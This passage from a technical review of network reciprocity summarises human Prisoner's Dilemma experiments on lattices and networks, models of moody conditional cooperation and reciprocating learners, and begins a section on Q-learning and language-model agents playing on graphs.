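A larger and longer experiment had the same result. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice where everyone had eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10 cents, and the other outcomes paid nothing. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 rounds with new neighbours each round, then 58 rounds with fixed neighbours in a new arrangement.

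Cooperation started above 50 per cent, fell for about 25 rounds and levelled off near 20 per cent. It stayed there while the neighbours kept changing. At the start of the last phase it jumped to 32 per cent, then sank back. The jump suggests that subjects thought cooperation was worth trying only when they would meet the same people again. The fixed lattice still ended up with no more cooperation than the shuffled one.

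The largest experiment compared a lattice with a heterogeneous network, in which a few nodes have many neighbours and most have few. Earlier simulations had suggested that such networks would especially favour cooperation. For *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues recruited 1,229 final-year students from 42 Spanish high schools. They placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. The payoffs were again 7, 10, 0 and 0. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 rounds with neighbours who changed every round.

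Cooperation followed nearly the same curve in both networks, dropping quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent and then drifting down to about 30. With changing neighbours, cooperation was already at this low level in the first round. In the heterogeneous network, well-connected students cooperated about as much as poorly connected ones, although there were too few well-connected students to be sure.

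The way payoffs were shown may have worked against the heterogeneous network. Students saw their neighbours' payoffs per link, not in total, so that nobody could guess how many neighbours someone had. Many of the simulations in which heterogeneous networks do well let players copy whoever has the highest total, which favours cooperators with many partners.

### Moody conditional cooperation

Grujić and colleagues first tested whether their subjects followed the rule from the lattice simulations, in which everyone copies the most successful player in the neighbourhood. More than 70 per cent of the choices fitted the rule, but with only two actions available, many choices fit by chance. The fit was just as good when the researchers reassigned the subjects' recorded sequences of actions to random positions on the lattice. Co-author Ángel Sánchez's slides, *There is no such thing as network reciprocity*,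 give 71.5 per cent for both real and randomised positions in one phase, and 76.9 against 76.8 per cent in the other. Simulated players who did follow the rule on a 13 × 13 lattice ended up either all defecting or nearly all cooperating, never near 20 per cent cooperation.

*Moody conditional cooperation* was the pattern that passed the same check. Subjects who had cooperated in the previous round were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Subjects who had defected were unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done, and if anything slightly less likely when many had cooperated. In the last phase, a subject who had just cooperated was more likely than not to do so again if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated.

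In the first phase, Grujić and colleagues classed 125 of the 169 subjects as moody conditional cooperators, 41 as people who always or mostly defected, and 3 as people who always or mostly cooperated. By the last phase, the numbers were 91, 69 and 9. A simulation with this mixture reproduced the overall level of cooperation and the spread of earnings, but one in which everyone followed the average rule got the spread wrong.

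Moody conditional cooperation is a memory-1 rule in which the share of cooperating neighbours replaces a single partner's last action. It is less forgiving than tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player who has defected returns to cooperation as soon as the partner cooperates. This makes it look like Grim, which never returns to cooperation. To check whether people were switching permanently to defection, Grujić and colleagues compared the first 20 rounds with the last 20. If people had been switching, those who had just cooperated should have become less likely to cooperate again, but they did not. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, however, attribute the slow decline of cooperation in their own experiment to a small but steady flow of moody conditional cooperators into permanent defection.

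The high-school students were also moody conditional cooperators on both networks. The largest difference in payoff per link that they saw between cooperating and defecting neighbours did not predict their next choice. Members of all three teams then reanalysed the data from three lattice experiments together in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014). They found no significant evidence for copying the best neighbour, or for rules that compare payoffs with one neighbour at a time. All three data sets supported moody conditional cooperation.

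If people behave like this, the graph should matter little, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had predicted before running their experiment. A short calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Suppose that someone who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.4 + 0.3f, where f is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and that someone who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2. If a share x of the population cooperates and neighbours' actions are roughly independent, f averages x, and cooperation settles where

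x = x(0.4 + 0.3x) + 0.2(1 − x).

The solution is x = 0.28. The degree k does not appear in the equation because people respond to the share of neighbours who cooperate, and that share averages x whether they have two neighbours or sixteen. A graph can affect x only if neighbours' actions become strongly correlated.

Semmann (2012) makes the stronger claim in the title of a commentary on the Spanish experiment, *Conditional cooperation can hinder network reciprocity*. The hindrance can arise at the edge of a cluster. In the theory, cooperators there keep helping neighbouring defectors, and the cluster grows if some of those defectors copy them. On a square lattice with a straight border, a cooperator at the edge has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one. With the numbers above, this cooperator continues with probability 0.63, compared with 0.7 deep inside the cluster. The defector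 across the border cooperates next with probability 0.2, the same as a defector far from any cooperator. Cooperators at the edge therefore give up more often than those inside, and they don't make the defectors next to them more likely to cooperate.

Subjects' lack of response to their neighbours' cooperation after defecting may partly reflect what experimenters showed them. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) analysed an online experiment in which groups of about 20 people played on random networks. Cooperating cost 50 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, and after every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Cooperation declined on the fixed networks, but subjects who had defected were more likely to switch to cooperation the more cooperating neighbours they had. In the regression, the odds of switching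 were about 2.2 times as high when all neighbours had cooperated as when none had.

In three earlier experiments on fixed networks, cooperation did not spread to defectors in this way. Subjects in those experiments also saw what each neighbour had earned, and defectors usually earned more. Jordan and colleagues suggest that this information discouraged defectors who would otherwise have started cooperating. If this is right, payoffs influence people even when they do not copy their most successful neighbour. The experiments also differed in their payoffs, networks and subjects, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

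### Cooperation that lasted

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reported a fixed network that did sustain cooperation. The researchers suspected that most earlier experiments had used payoffs too low to satisfy the b/c > k rule. They arranged subjects on a ring and linked each one to the nearest k/2 people on either side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. Subjects chose one action for all neighbours, and afterwards saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

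In the first experiment, 109 subjects at Yale played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight, with k = 2 and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high on the fixed ring but declined when the software reshuffled positions before every round, as subjects knew it would. For a session of average size, the published regression implies about 76 per cent cooperation in the second half of the game with fixed neighbours and 58 per cent with shuffled ones.

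The second experiment tested the rule itself. Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people online and had them play 15 rounds in sessions of about 24, without telling them the number of rounds. They tested all nine combinations of degree k and b/c, with each set to 2, 4 or 6. For the three combinations in which b/c was above k, they added a shuffled control.

When b/c exceeded k, cooperation held steady in the second half of the game; otherwise it kept falling. Regression estimates of cooperation in the final round were about 53 per cent when b/c exceeded k and 36 per cent when it did not, from similar starting levels of 61 to 65 per cent. Final cooperation was no higher when b/c equalled k than when it was below k. The advantage of having b/c above k remained after the researchers controlled for b/c, so a high benefit alone does not explain it. When b/c exceeded k but neighbours were shuffled,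 cooperation declined to about 42 per cent.

Rand and colleagues attribute cooperation to clustering. They measured assortment as the share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate minus the share of a defector's neighbours who do. Assortment averaged 0.14 over all rounds when b/c exceeded k, and was close to zero when b/c did not exceed k or when neighbours were shuffled. With b/c above k, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

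They also counted how often cooperators with only cooperating neighbours switched to defection. This happened 14.1 per cent of the time when b/c was at most k, but only 5.1 per cent of the time when it was higher. Spontaneous switching breaks up clusters of cooperators, so in theory cooperation needs a higher b/c when switching is common. At a switching rate of 5.1 per cent, Rand and colleagues calculate that b/c must exceed about 3.35 at k = 2 and 4.99 at k = 4, as it did in all their successful treatments. They suggest that Traulsen's subjects switched so often because they had correctly judged that the game did not favour cooperation. Grujić and colleagues had similarly argued that some of the apparent randomness in people's choices is deliberate. On either view, people's rate of switching depends partly on the game, whereas the theory assumes it is fixed.

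### What shuffling removes

The comparison with shuffled neighbours shows that a fixed network mattered in Rand and colleagues' experiments, but not why. Reshuffling positions breaks up any cluster of cooperators. It also ends repeated contact with the same partners, so a subject who cooperates can expect little in return from the people who benefited. Clustering and direct reciprocity therefore both predict that cooperation will fall when positions are reshuffled.

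For a given number of neighbours k, shuffling removes repeated contact more thoroughly in larger groups. With N players, a current neighbour is a neighbour again in the next round with probability k/(N − 1).

| Shuffled treatment | Players | Neighbours | Chance of meeting the same person in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 27% |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | about 8 | 2 | about 27% |
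| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | about 24 | 2 or 4 | about 9% or 17% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 0.6% |

In a group of eight, shuffled players still meet each other about 13 times in 50 rounds, so they have some reason to keep the group cooperative. This may be why cooperation in the shuffled Yale sessions was still above half. It may also explain a disagreement about how people react to shuffling. On the 169-player lattice, moody conditional cooperators stopped rewarding cooperation when their neighbours changed every round, and Grujić and colleagues took this as a sign of direct reciprocity. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed Traulsen's 16-player groups and found no difference in how people changed their actions between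 fixed and shuffled neighbours, but the two treatments are less different in groups that small. The order of play may also matter, because the 169 players had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours when the shuffling began, while Traulsen's two treatments were played by separate groups.

Rand and colleagues consider whether repeated play, rather than the network, could explain their result. They answer that in the earlier experiments, and in their own treatments with b/c below k, people also met the same neighbours repeatedly, yet cooperation collapsed. Repetition is therefore not always enough to sustain cooperation, but it might be enough when b/c is high, because reciprocity yields higher payoffs when benefits are larger.

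With one action for all neighbours, reciprocity also pays better when there are fewer of them. Suppose that people become more likely to cooperate, by m in total, as the share of their neighbours who cooperate rises from none to all. If one person cooperates instead of defecting, each of the k neighbours sees a share that is 1/k higher and becomes m/k more likely to cooperate. Together they return an expected mb in the next round. Cooperating cost kc, so the return covers the cost if

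b/c > k/m.

Since m cannot exceed 1, this threshold is at least k. Returns in later rounds lower it somewhat, but it still rises with k. People who cooperate because they expect their neighbours to respond can therefore be sensitive to the same comparison between b/c and k that the clustering rule uses, but for a different reason. Controlling for b/c does not separate the two explanations, because both depend on k. Under shuffling, the extra benefit mb goes to whoever the neighbours meet next.

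The assortment of 0.14 does not settle whether people copied more successful neighbours either, since it measures only how similar neighbours' actions are. People who respond to each other come to act alike even if nobody copies a more successful neighbour. The assortment is also small compared with the theory's clusters, which, without spontaneous switching, settle at about 1/(k − 1), or 1 with two neighbours and a third with four. A cooperator in these experiments paid 10 points per neighbour, and an assortment of 0.14 returned only 5.7 points when b was 40 and 8.5 when b was 60. Cooperators should therefore have earned slightly less than defectors overall. In Rand and colleagues' regression they earned about 7 points less per round, though the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Assortment began near zero and rose during the game, so cooperators probably did better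 in later rounds. Still, if people had only been copying higher earners, clustering this weak would have given cooperation little support.

Rand and colleagues are cautious about the mechanism, noting that the rule comes from a theory that assumes players merely copy their neighbours and ignores how long people expect the game to last. They also suggest how the rule might matter to people who copy nobody. When b/c exceeds k, the benefit b from a single cooperating neighbour is greater than the cost kc of cooperating with all k neighbours. A person willing to cooperate as long as it leaves them no worse off than mutual defection would then need only one cooperating neighbour.

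### Low payoffs or the wrong kind of player

Rand and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the payoffs, which in most of those experiments did not satisfy the rule. The Spanish group argues instead that people do not copy successful neighbours, so the theory behind the rule does not describe them, whatever the payoffs.

Checking the payoffs requires a version of the rule for games that are not donation games, such as the one with payoffs of 7, 10, 0 and 0. This version follows from the σ condition in the section on many competing strategies, with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1). Write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. Selection then favours cooperation if

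(R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S) > k.

For a donation game the left side is b/c. For the Spanish payoffs it is 17/3, or 5.67.

| Experiment, fixed neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Degree k | Rounds | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | 25 | declined from 70% |
| Jordan and colleagues | 2 | about 3, on average | 5, on average | declined |
| Grujić and colleagues | 5.67 | 8 | 47 and 58 | fell to about 20% |
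| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | 51 | fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, heterogeneous network | 5.67 | about 3, on average | 51 | fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, first experiment | 6 | 2 | 50 | stable, about 76% |
| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | 4 or 6, above k | 2 or 4 | 15 | stable, about 53% at the end |
| Rand and colleagues, second experiment | 2 to 6, at most k | 2 to 6 | 15 | fell to about 36% |

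The low-payoff explanation accounts for most of the failures. It also applies to *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), in which groups of 24 played a public goods game on five networks, ranging from disconnected cliques to a random regular graph. The study found no effect of network structure on average contributions. Rand and colleagues calculate an equivalent b/c of 2.67 for that game, which is less than the five neighbours each player had.

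It does not cover the largest experiment. Both of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' networks satisfied the rule, but cooperation fell to 30 per cent on each. Rand and colleagues object that each network was run only once, and that high-school students may experiment more than older subjects. The lack of replication is a weakness, though a lattice of 625 people has room for many clusters and none of the expected benefit appeared. The objection about experimentation is stronger, because Rand and colleagues' calculated thresholds imply that at k = 4 even 5 per cent spontaneous switching raises the required ratio to about 5, so a ratio of 5.67 leaves little margin.

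Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) also satisfied the rule, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours, but did not find stable cooperation. However, they had not told subjects the payoffs, which gave the subjects a reason to try different choices.

The closest match among Rand and colleagues' treatments, with k = 4 and b/c = 6, was in the stable group but lasted only 15 rounds. On the Spanish lattices, cooperation took about 25 rounds to level off in one experiment, and in the other it was still drifting down after the first quick drop. Fifteen rounds may therefore be too few to tell a stable level from a slow decline when b/c is only just above the threshold. The Yale experiment lasted 50 rounds, but its b/c was three times k.

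*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (2018) supports the earlier finding that fixed networks can help cooperation. It reports that networks stabilised cooperation, more strongly in smaller neighbourhoods. Letting subjects punish one another at a cost weakened this effect by lowering assortment and payoffs, especially in larger neighbourhoods.

The claim that people do not copy successful neighbours has held up better than the claim that networks never help. Rand and colleagues showed subjects their neighbours' payoffs, which copying requires, but tested when cooperation lasted, not whether people copied. Their results are consistent with people cooperating because their neighbours respond, and finding this worthwhile only when the benefit is large and the neighbours are few.

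Experiments on groups without a larger network suggest why having few neighbours would help such people. *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas* reports games in groups of two to five. Cooperation in pairs dipped at first and then rose significantly, while larger groups behaved qualitatively differently. In a group larger than two, a player who must choose one action towards everyone cannot retaliate against a defector without also hurting any members who cooperated.

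*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* adds that copying a successful neighbour would often be a poor idea anyway, because that neighbour may have very different neighbours. Its model replaces copying with reciprocity and planning based on a player's own expected payoffs.

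## Learning from one's own reward instead of copying neighbours

An *own-reward learner* adjusts its behaviour based on the payoffs it receives, without copying more successful neighbours. Most learning algorithms work this way. People may also be closer to own-reward learners than to the imitators in the theory, since they showed little sign of copying high earners in the experiments. The b/c > k rule does not cover own-reward learners, because it describes how unconditional cooperation spreads when agents copy their neighbours.

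### Why clusters dissolve without copying

*Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* shows the effect of copying with a 2 × 2 block of unconditional cooperators among defectors on a square lattice. Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. A defector next to the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns 5. If that defector copies the cooperator, the block grows, but the new cooperator's payoff falls from 5 to 1 because it now loses 4 by helping its neighbours and still receives help from only one.

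A learner that follows its own reward would keep defecting in the same position. The four cooperators would also switch to defecting if they learned this way, since each could earn 10 by doing so. Copying neighbours favours cooperation here because b/c is above 4, even though each individual earns more by defecting.

On any graph, if an agent's neighbours ignore its past actions, the help it receives is the same whatever it does, so each act of cooperation lowers its payoff by c. A larger b does not change this, and neither does patience, because the same loss recurs in every future round. On a sparse graph the agent has fewer neighbours to help, so the loss is smaller, but cooperating still lowers its payoff.

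Own-reward learners that keep cooperating anyway may do so for two reasons. Their neighbours may respond to what they do, so that cooperating now brings help later. Or the learning process may not settle on the action with the highest reward. An agent that explores will sometimes cooperate at random. An agent with an *aspiration level* accepts any payoff above a target and may never look for a better one. If neighbours' updates are *correlated*, so that they tend to start and stop cooperating together, an agent may attribute gains that came from its neighbours to its own cooperation.

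### Learners that ignore their neighbours' payoffs

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared seven update rules on six kinds of population. Each player cooperated with a probability that started at a random value and did not depend on what its neighbours had done. In each round, a player took the same action towards all its neighbours. The artificial networks had 1,000 players with an average of ten neighbours each. Two real networks came from email traffic at a university and from users of an encryption program. A well-mixed population, in which players drew new random neighbours every round, served as a comparison. One of the two main sets of payoffs was a donation game with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5.

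| Update rule | Uses neighbours' payoffs | Cooperation with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare payoffs with one random neighbour and copy it if it earned more | yes | mostly none, a little on networks with hubs |
| Copy high earners, by death-birth updating or by always copying the best | yes | survives on static networks, none in the well-mixed population |
| Copy a random neighbour whatever it earned | no | stays near its starting level on every network |
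| Best response | no | none on any network |
| Aspiration-based learning | no | 0.3 to 0.4 on every network |

The best-response players moved their probability of cooperating in small steps towards whichever action would have earned more against their neighbours' last actions. In this game, cooperating would always have earned 0.5 less per neighbour, so every player's probability fell to zero. Larger steps only made this happen sooner. Some cooperation persisted when cooperating with a defector earned the same as defecting against one, but the donation game rules this out because c is above zero.

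Aspiration-based learning is an exception. After each round, a player compares its payoff per neighbour with its aspiration level and becomes more likely to repeat its action if the payoff was higher, and less likely if it was lower. Cooperation did not die out with an aspiration level of 0.5, halfway between the payoffs from mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

A short calculation shows why. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector earns about 1.5x per neighbour and a cooperator 1.5x − 0.5. Once x drops below one third, defectors earn less than 0.5, become dissatisfied and start trying cooperation. Cooperators are dissatisfied whenever x is below two thirds. The two pressures balance where

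x²(1 − 1.5x) = (1 − x)²(0.5 − 1.5x).

The x² on the left combines the share of players who cooperated with the size of the step each takes away from cooperating, and the bracket is the amount by which cooperators fell short of their aspiration. The right side does the same for defectors. The solution, x ≈ 0.28, does not depend on the degree k. It is slightly below the simulated range, perhaps because the calculation ignores chance differences between neighbourhoods.

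These players would earn more by always defecting, and they keep cooperating only because their rule does not maximise payoff. Cooperation rose to about half when even the payoff from mutual cooperation was below the aspiration level. Sparse graphs had no advantage, and letting players adapt their aspirations to past payoffs did not produce a network effect either. Random exploration also sustains some cooperation, but less. An agent that chooses at random in one round out of ten and otherwise defects cooperates 5 per cent of the time on any graph.

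Cimini and Sánchez conclude that network reciprocity is absent in general when players ignore their neighbours' payoffs. They tested three such rules, and in all three a player's chance of cooperating did not depend on how a particular neighbour had behaved. But the graph can still affect cooperation if agents ignore their neighbours' payoffs and react to their actions.

### Reciprocators who look ahead

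Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi modelled such agents in the paper that supplied the lattice example. An agent knows how each neighbour has treated it but not what any neighbour earns. It is either an unconditional defector or a reciprocator. A reciprocator cooperates with each neighbour until that neighbour exploits it, and then *abstains*, so the two do not play and earn nothing from each other.

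Abstaining withholds b from a defector, just as tit-for-tat's retaliation does, but the defector can tell abstention from defection, so it knows that its reciprocating neighbour is willing to cooperate. The reciprocator cannot see whether the defector has changed, so it has to offer to play again from time to time.

In each round, every agent reconsiders its strategy with probability u, which is 0.05 in the main simulations. When t rounds have passed since a neighbour exploited it, a reciprocator offers to play with probability 1 − (1 − u)ᵗ, the chance that the neighbour has reconsidered in the meantime. At u = 0.05, an abstention lasts 4.56 rounds on average.

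An agent that reconsiders its strategy estimates its total earnings over the next h rounds as a reciprocator and as a defector, assuming that its neighbours will keep their current strategies. It then chooses the strategy with the larger total instead of copying a neighbour.

Looking only one round ahead leads to defection, because neighbours punish a defector by abstaining only from the second round on. Suppose that an agent and all its neighbours are reciprocators who have just cooperated. If the agent looks one round ahead (h = 1), it expects b − c from each neighbour if it cooperates and b if it defects. If it looks two rounds ahead (h = 2), it expects 2(b − c) from cooperating, but only 1.05b from defecting: b in the first round and 0.05b in the second, because the neighbour will probably abstain. Cooperating is better if 2(b − c) > 1.05b, which gives b/c > 2.11. Repeating the calculation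 with Dercole and colleagues' formulas gives the following critical ratios.

| Rounds predicted, h | Critical b/c for a reciprocator among reciprocators |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 1.40 |
| no limit | 1.26 |

Cooperation also fails without reciprocity, however far ahead agents look, because reciprocators that never abstained would be unconditional cooperators.

### A threshold that rises with degree

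The ratios in the table are the same for any number of neighbours, because every neighbour in that example cooperates. The degree matters when some of them defect. Reciprocators lose c each time they test whether a defector has changed. Let P be the long-run chance that a reciprocator and a defector play each other in a given round, if neither changes strategy. The model's formula for P is

(1 − u)P² = u(1 − P),

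which gives P ≈ 0.20 at u = 0.05. The average abstention of 4.56 rounds implies a slightly lower figure, one round in 5.56, or 0.18.

Now consider an agent with k neighbours, j of them reciprocators, that looks infinitely far ahead. As a reciprocator, it earns j(b − c) per round from the reciprocators and loses (k − j)Pc to the defectors. As a defector, it earns jPb, because the reciprocators play it only a fraction P of the time. Reciprocating is better if

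b/c > 1 + (k/j) × P/(1 − P).

The hardest case is an agent with the largest degree on the graph, k_max, and only one reciprocating neighbour. Setting k = k_max and j = 1 gives

b/c > 1 + k_max × P/(1 − P),

which is about 2.0 when k_max is 4 and 3.1 when it is 8. Above this bound, any agent with at least one reciprocating neighbour prefers to reciprocate, so reciprocity spreads to the whole graph from any two neighbouring reciprocators.

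Agents that never copy thus face a condition much like b/c > k. The threshold rises by only about 0.26 for each extra neighbour, compared with 1 in the b/c > k rule. It also rises for a different reason, because a reciprocator has to recover what it loses to defecting neighbours from the few that cooperate. If it never gave defectors another chance, P would be 0 and the threshold would be 1 at any degree.

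Dercole and colleagues include the infinite horizon because it is simple. They accept that it makes little sense in their model, because agents assume that their neighbours will not change, which is reasonable only over a few rounds. The requirements are higher with a five-round horizon than with an infinite one.

| Condition | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite horizon, one reciprocating neighbour | 2.0 | 3.1 |
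| h = 5, defector whose only reciprocating neighbour was exploited in the last round | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| h = 5, upper bound that covers every case | 10.3 | 19.6 |

The middle row follows from the paper's formula for a defector's expected gain from switching. Its value is higher than the first row's because the exploited neighbour will probably abstain for several of the five rounds, leaving little time to benefit from cooperation. The upper bound is very cautious because it combines worst cases that do not occur together. In simulations with 1,000 agents, starting from 1 per cent reciprocators, the thresholds were far lower. They rose when the average degree doubled from 4 to 8 and fell when agents looked further ahead.

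The formula also shows how a graph can help cooperation without copying. The condition depends on k/j, the inverse of the share of neighbours who reciprocate. On a lattice with four neighbours, a single reciprocator makes up a quarter of an agent's neighbourhood. On the complete graph of 1,000 agents, ten reciprocators make up 1 per cent of each agent's neighbourhood, and the infinite-horizon condition requires b/c to exceed about 27. The simulations covered b/c ratios from 20 to 60 on the complete graph and from 1 to 6 on the sparse graphs. If half of each agent's neighbours reciprocate, the condition is b/c > 1.51 at any degree. Consistent with this, degree made less difference in the simulations that began with half the agents reciprocating.

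A sparse graph therefore still supports cooperation by concentrating cooperators locally, as it does for imitators, but here the concentration gives each agent its own reason to reciprocate. Dercole and colleagues call this network reciprocity, using the term for any case where cooperation requires b/c to be large compared with some measure of connectivity. The term usually has a narrower meaning, a mechanism that works without memory, whereas cooperation in this model fails without it.

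Cooperation also starts more easily than under copying. A lone reciprocator returns to defection as soon as it reconsiders, but any of its k neighbours may reconsider first, and above the threshold that neighbour starts to reciprocate. With four neighbours and u = 0.05, this happens about 78 per cent of the time. Under the b/c > k rule, a single cooperator's chance of taking over only has to exceed 1/N. When Dercole and colleagues simulated unconditional players who copied neighbours under strong selection, also starting from 1 per cent cooperators, cooperation disappeared at every b/c up to 5,000, except on scale-free networks whose hubs started as cooperators.

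Hubs made less difference to the reciprocators. The best-connected node in the scale-free networks with average degree 4 had about 82 neighbours. If only one of them reciprocated, the infinite-horizon condition would require b/c above 22 for the hub to reciprocate, while an agent with two neighbours would need only 1.5. Cooperation can spread among the poorly connected agents first, until enough of a hub's neighbours reciprocate for the hub to do so too. The threshold for complete cooperation was modestly higher when hubs started as defectors and modestly lower when they started as reciprocators. These results fit the Spanish high-school experiment, where a heterogeneous network made no difference, better than the predictions from copying do.

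The results held with errors of up to 50 per cent in the agents' predictions, but the benefit of a sparse graph disappeared when choices became almost random. In that case, agents who expected to gain one unit by switching did so only 52.5 per cent of the time.

The model's main weakness is that its agents already know the rules everybody else follows and how often others reconsider, which a learner would have to discover. The model also has only two strategies, with no unconditional cooperators that could spread among the reciprocators by drift and then let defectors in. Abstention seems to matter less, because Dercole and colleagues expect similar results for other reciprocating strategies, though they ran only preliminary simulations with tit-for-tat.

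### Learning how much to reciprocate

Agents in that model choose between two ready-made strategies. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a preprint from October, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) let learners adjust how strongly they reciprocate. Each learner has a reactive-1 strategy, which cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects. The difference r = p − q is the learner's *degree of reciprocity*, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for ALLC and ALLD. Both probabilities stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small error rate, and the games never end.

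The best-response argument takes an exact form here. If learner 1 cooperates in a share x₁ of rounds, its partner cooperates in a share

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁,

and learner 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ per round. Each unit of extra cooperation therefore costs c and brings back br₂. Cooperating more pays only if

r₂ > c/b.

Partners who ignore the learner's actions have r₂ = 0, so the learner never gains by cooperating with them. The condition resembles the earlier one for tit-for-tat, w > c/b, but here the partners always meet again, so the return on cooperation depends on how strongly the partner reacts rather than on the chance of meeting again.

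Learners update their strategies by *gradient ascent*. Each learner plays everybody in the population and calculates how a small change in p or q would affect its average payoff if everybody else's strategy stayed fixed. It then moves p and q in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. All learners update at the same time, and the size of a learner's step depends on its *learning rate*. The main simulations had 2,500 learners with random initial strategies and b/c = 2.

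When all learning rates were equal, the population ended at ALLD. When they varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, it approached generous tit-for-tat, with p near 1 and q near 1 − c/b (here 0.5), and payoffs were close to those of full cooperation.

At first, both populations move towards defection. Random strategies are on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so defecting gives a higher payoff, and learners lower both p and q. Soon no learner forgives a defection. Once most partners defect almost all the time, a learner's p hardly affects its payoff, because its partners rarely cooperate. Against a population of pure defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that started with a high p have changed little by this point, so they lose their forgiveness but keep most of their reciprocity. If all learners learn at the same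 speed, no highly reciprocal group remains.

What happens next depends on how reciprocity is distributed when q has reached its minimum everywhere. Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for each outcome. For tit-for-tat, the condition is that the population average of

(br − c)(r + 1)

is positive. In a mixture of tit-for-tat and ALLD players, with b/c = 2, this requires more than a third to play tit-for-tat. Every learner then gains by reciprocating more, which in turn raises the average. If learners could not change q, all of them would end at tit-for-tat. But once everyone's r is above c/b, forgiving more also pays, so in the full model they move on towards generous tit-for-tat. For ALLD, the condition is stricter than a negative average, because it has to rule out a gain for every learner, and highly reciprocal partners carry extra weight.

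Neither simulated population met either condition when forgiveness first reached its minimum. The population with equal learning rates met the condition for ALLD later, while the population with varied learning rates left the unforgiving state before meeting the condition for tit-for-tat. The theorem therefore explains the two directions of movement but does not predict the outcome of the main simulation, which used varied learning rates.

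Generous tit-for-tat is a fragile resting point. Its r is exactly c/b, so a partner earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to change. After Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed the strategies of a random part of the population, p returned to its maximum in all 500 runs with varied learning rates and in none of the 500 runs with equal rates.

In the equal-rate case, learners that start with the same strategy change identically at every step. They still move towards defection if their common r is below c/b, at least for small enough steps. Each would gain b − c per partner if all switched from defection to cooperation together, but each calculates the effect of its own change while holding the others fixed. This kind of correlated updating is therefore not enough to produce cooperation. A learner that only compared its payoffs before and after a joint change could instead conclude that cooperation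 is better. Simulated Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience, are closer to this case.

Small random errors (noise) in the updates had a similar effect to varied learning rates. With noise, a population with equal learning rates also reached something close to generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of learners still ended in mutual defection. Noise works differently here than in the aspiration model because these partners respond to one another and can make cooperation rewarding.

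The model has no graph. Every learner plays every other, so there are no clusters and no limit on the number of partners, and cooperation comes only from reciprocity. On a sparse graph, each learner would instead adjust to the average of its k neighbours, and some of the findings suggest this could make cooperation harder to learn. Noise helped a population but not a pair, and the outcome varied from run to run with ten learners but was almost the same every time with 1,000. Wolfe and Plotkin also cite earlier work by McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, in which pairs of gradient learners typically failed to cooperate fully, but a large population whose members rarely met the same partner could succeed. A learner with fewer partners can remember and reward each one more easily, but it may lack the few highly reciprocal partners it needs to discover that cooperation raises its own reward.

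## Reinforcement learners and language-model agents on graphs

Wolfe and Plotkin's learners could calculate how a small change in strategy would affect their payoffs, but most artificial agents have to find this out by acting. Researchers have put two kinds of these agents on graphs. Reinforcement learners estimate each action's payoff from experience, while language models receive a description of the game and reply with an action. Whether either kind can reciprocate depends on its *state*, the information it has when it chooses. An agent whose state contains nothing about its neighbours cannot respond to their cooperation or defection in the next round, however well it learns.

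### How Q-learning works

*Q-learning* is the algorithm in nearly all the graph studies of reinforcement learning below. The learner keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each combination of a state and an action. The number estimates the total reward, now and later, from taking that action in that state. Each round has three steps:

- The learner takes the action with the higher Q-value in its current state. In a small share ε of rounds it explores, choosing at random.
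- It receives its payoff and observes the new state.
- It updates the Q-value of the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + γ × best Q in the new state)

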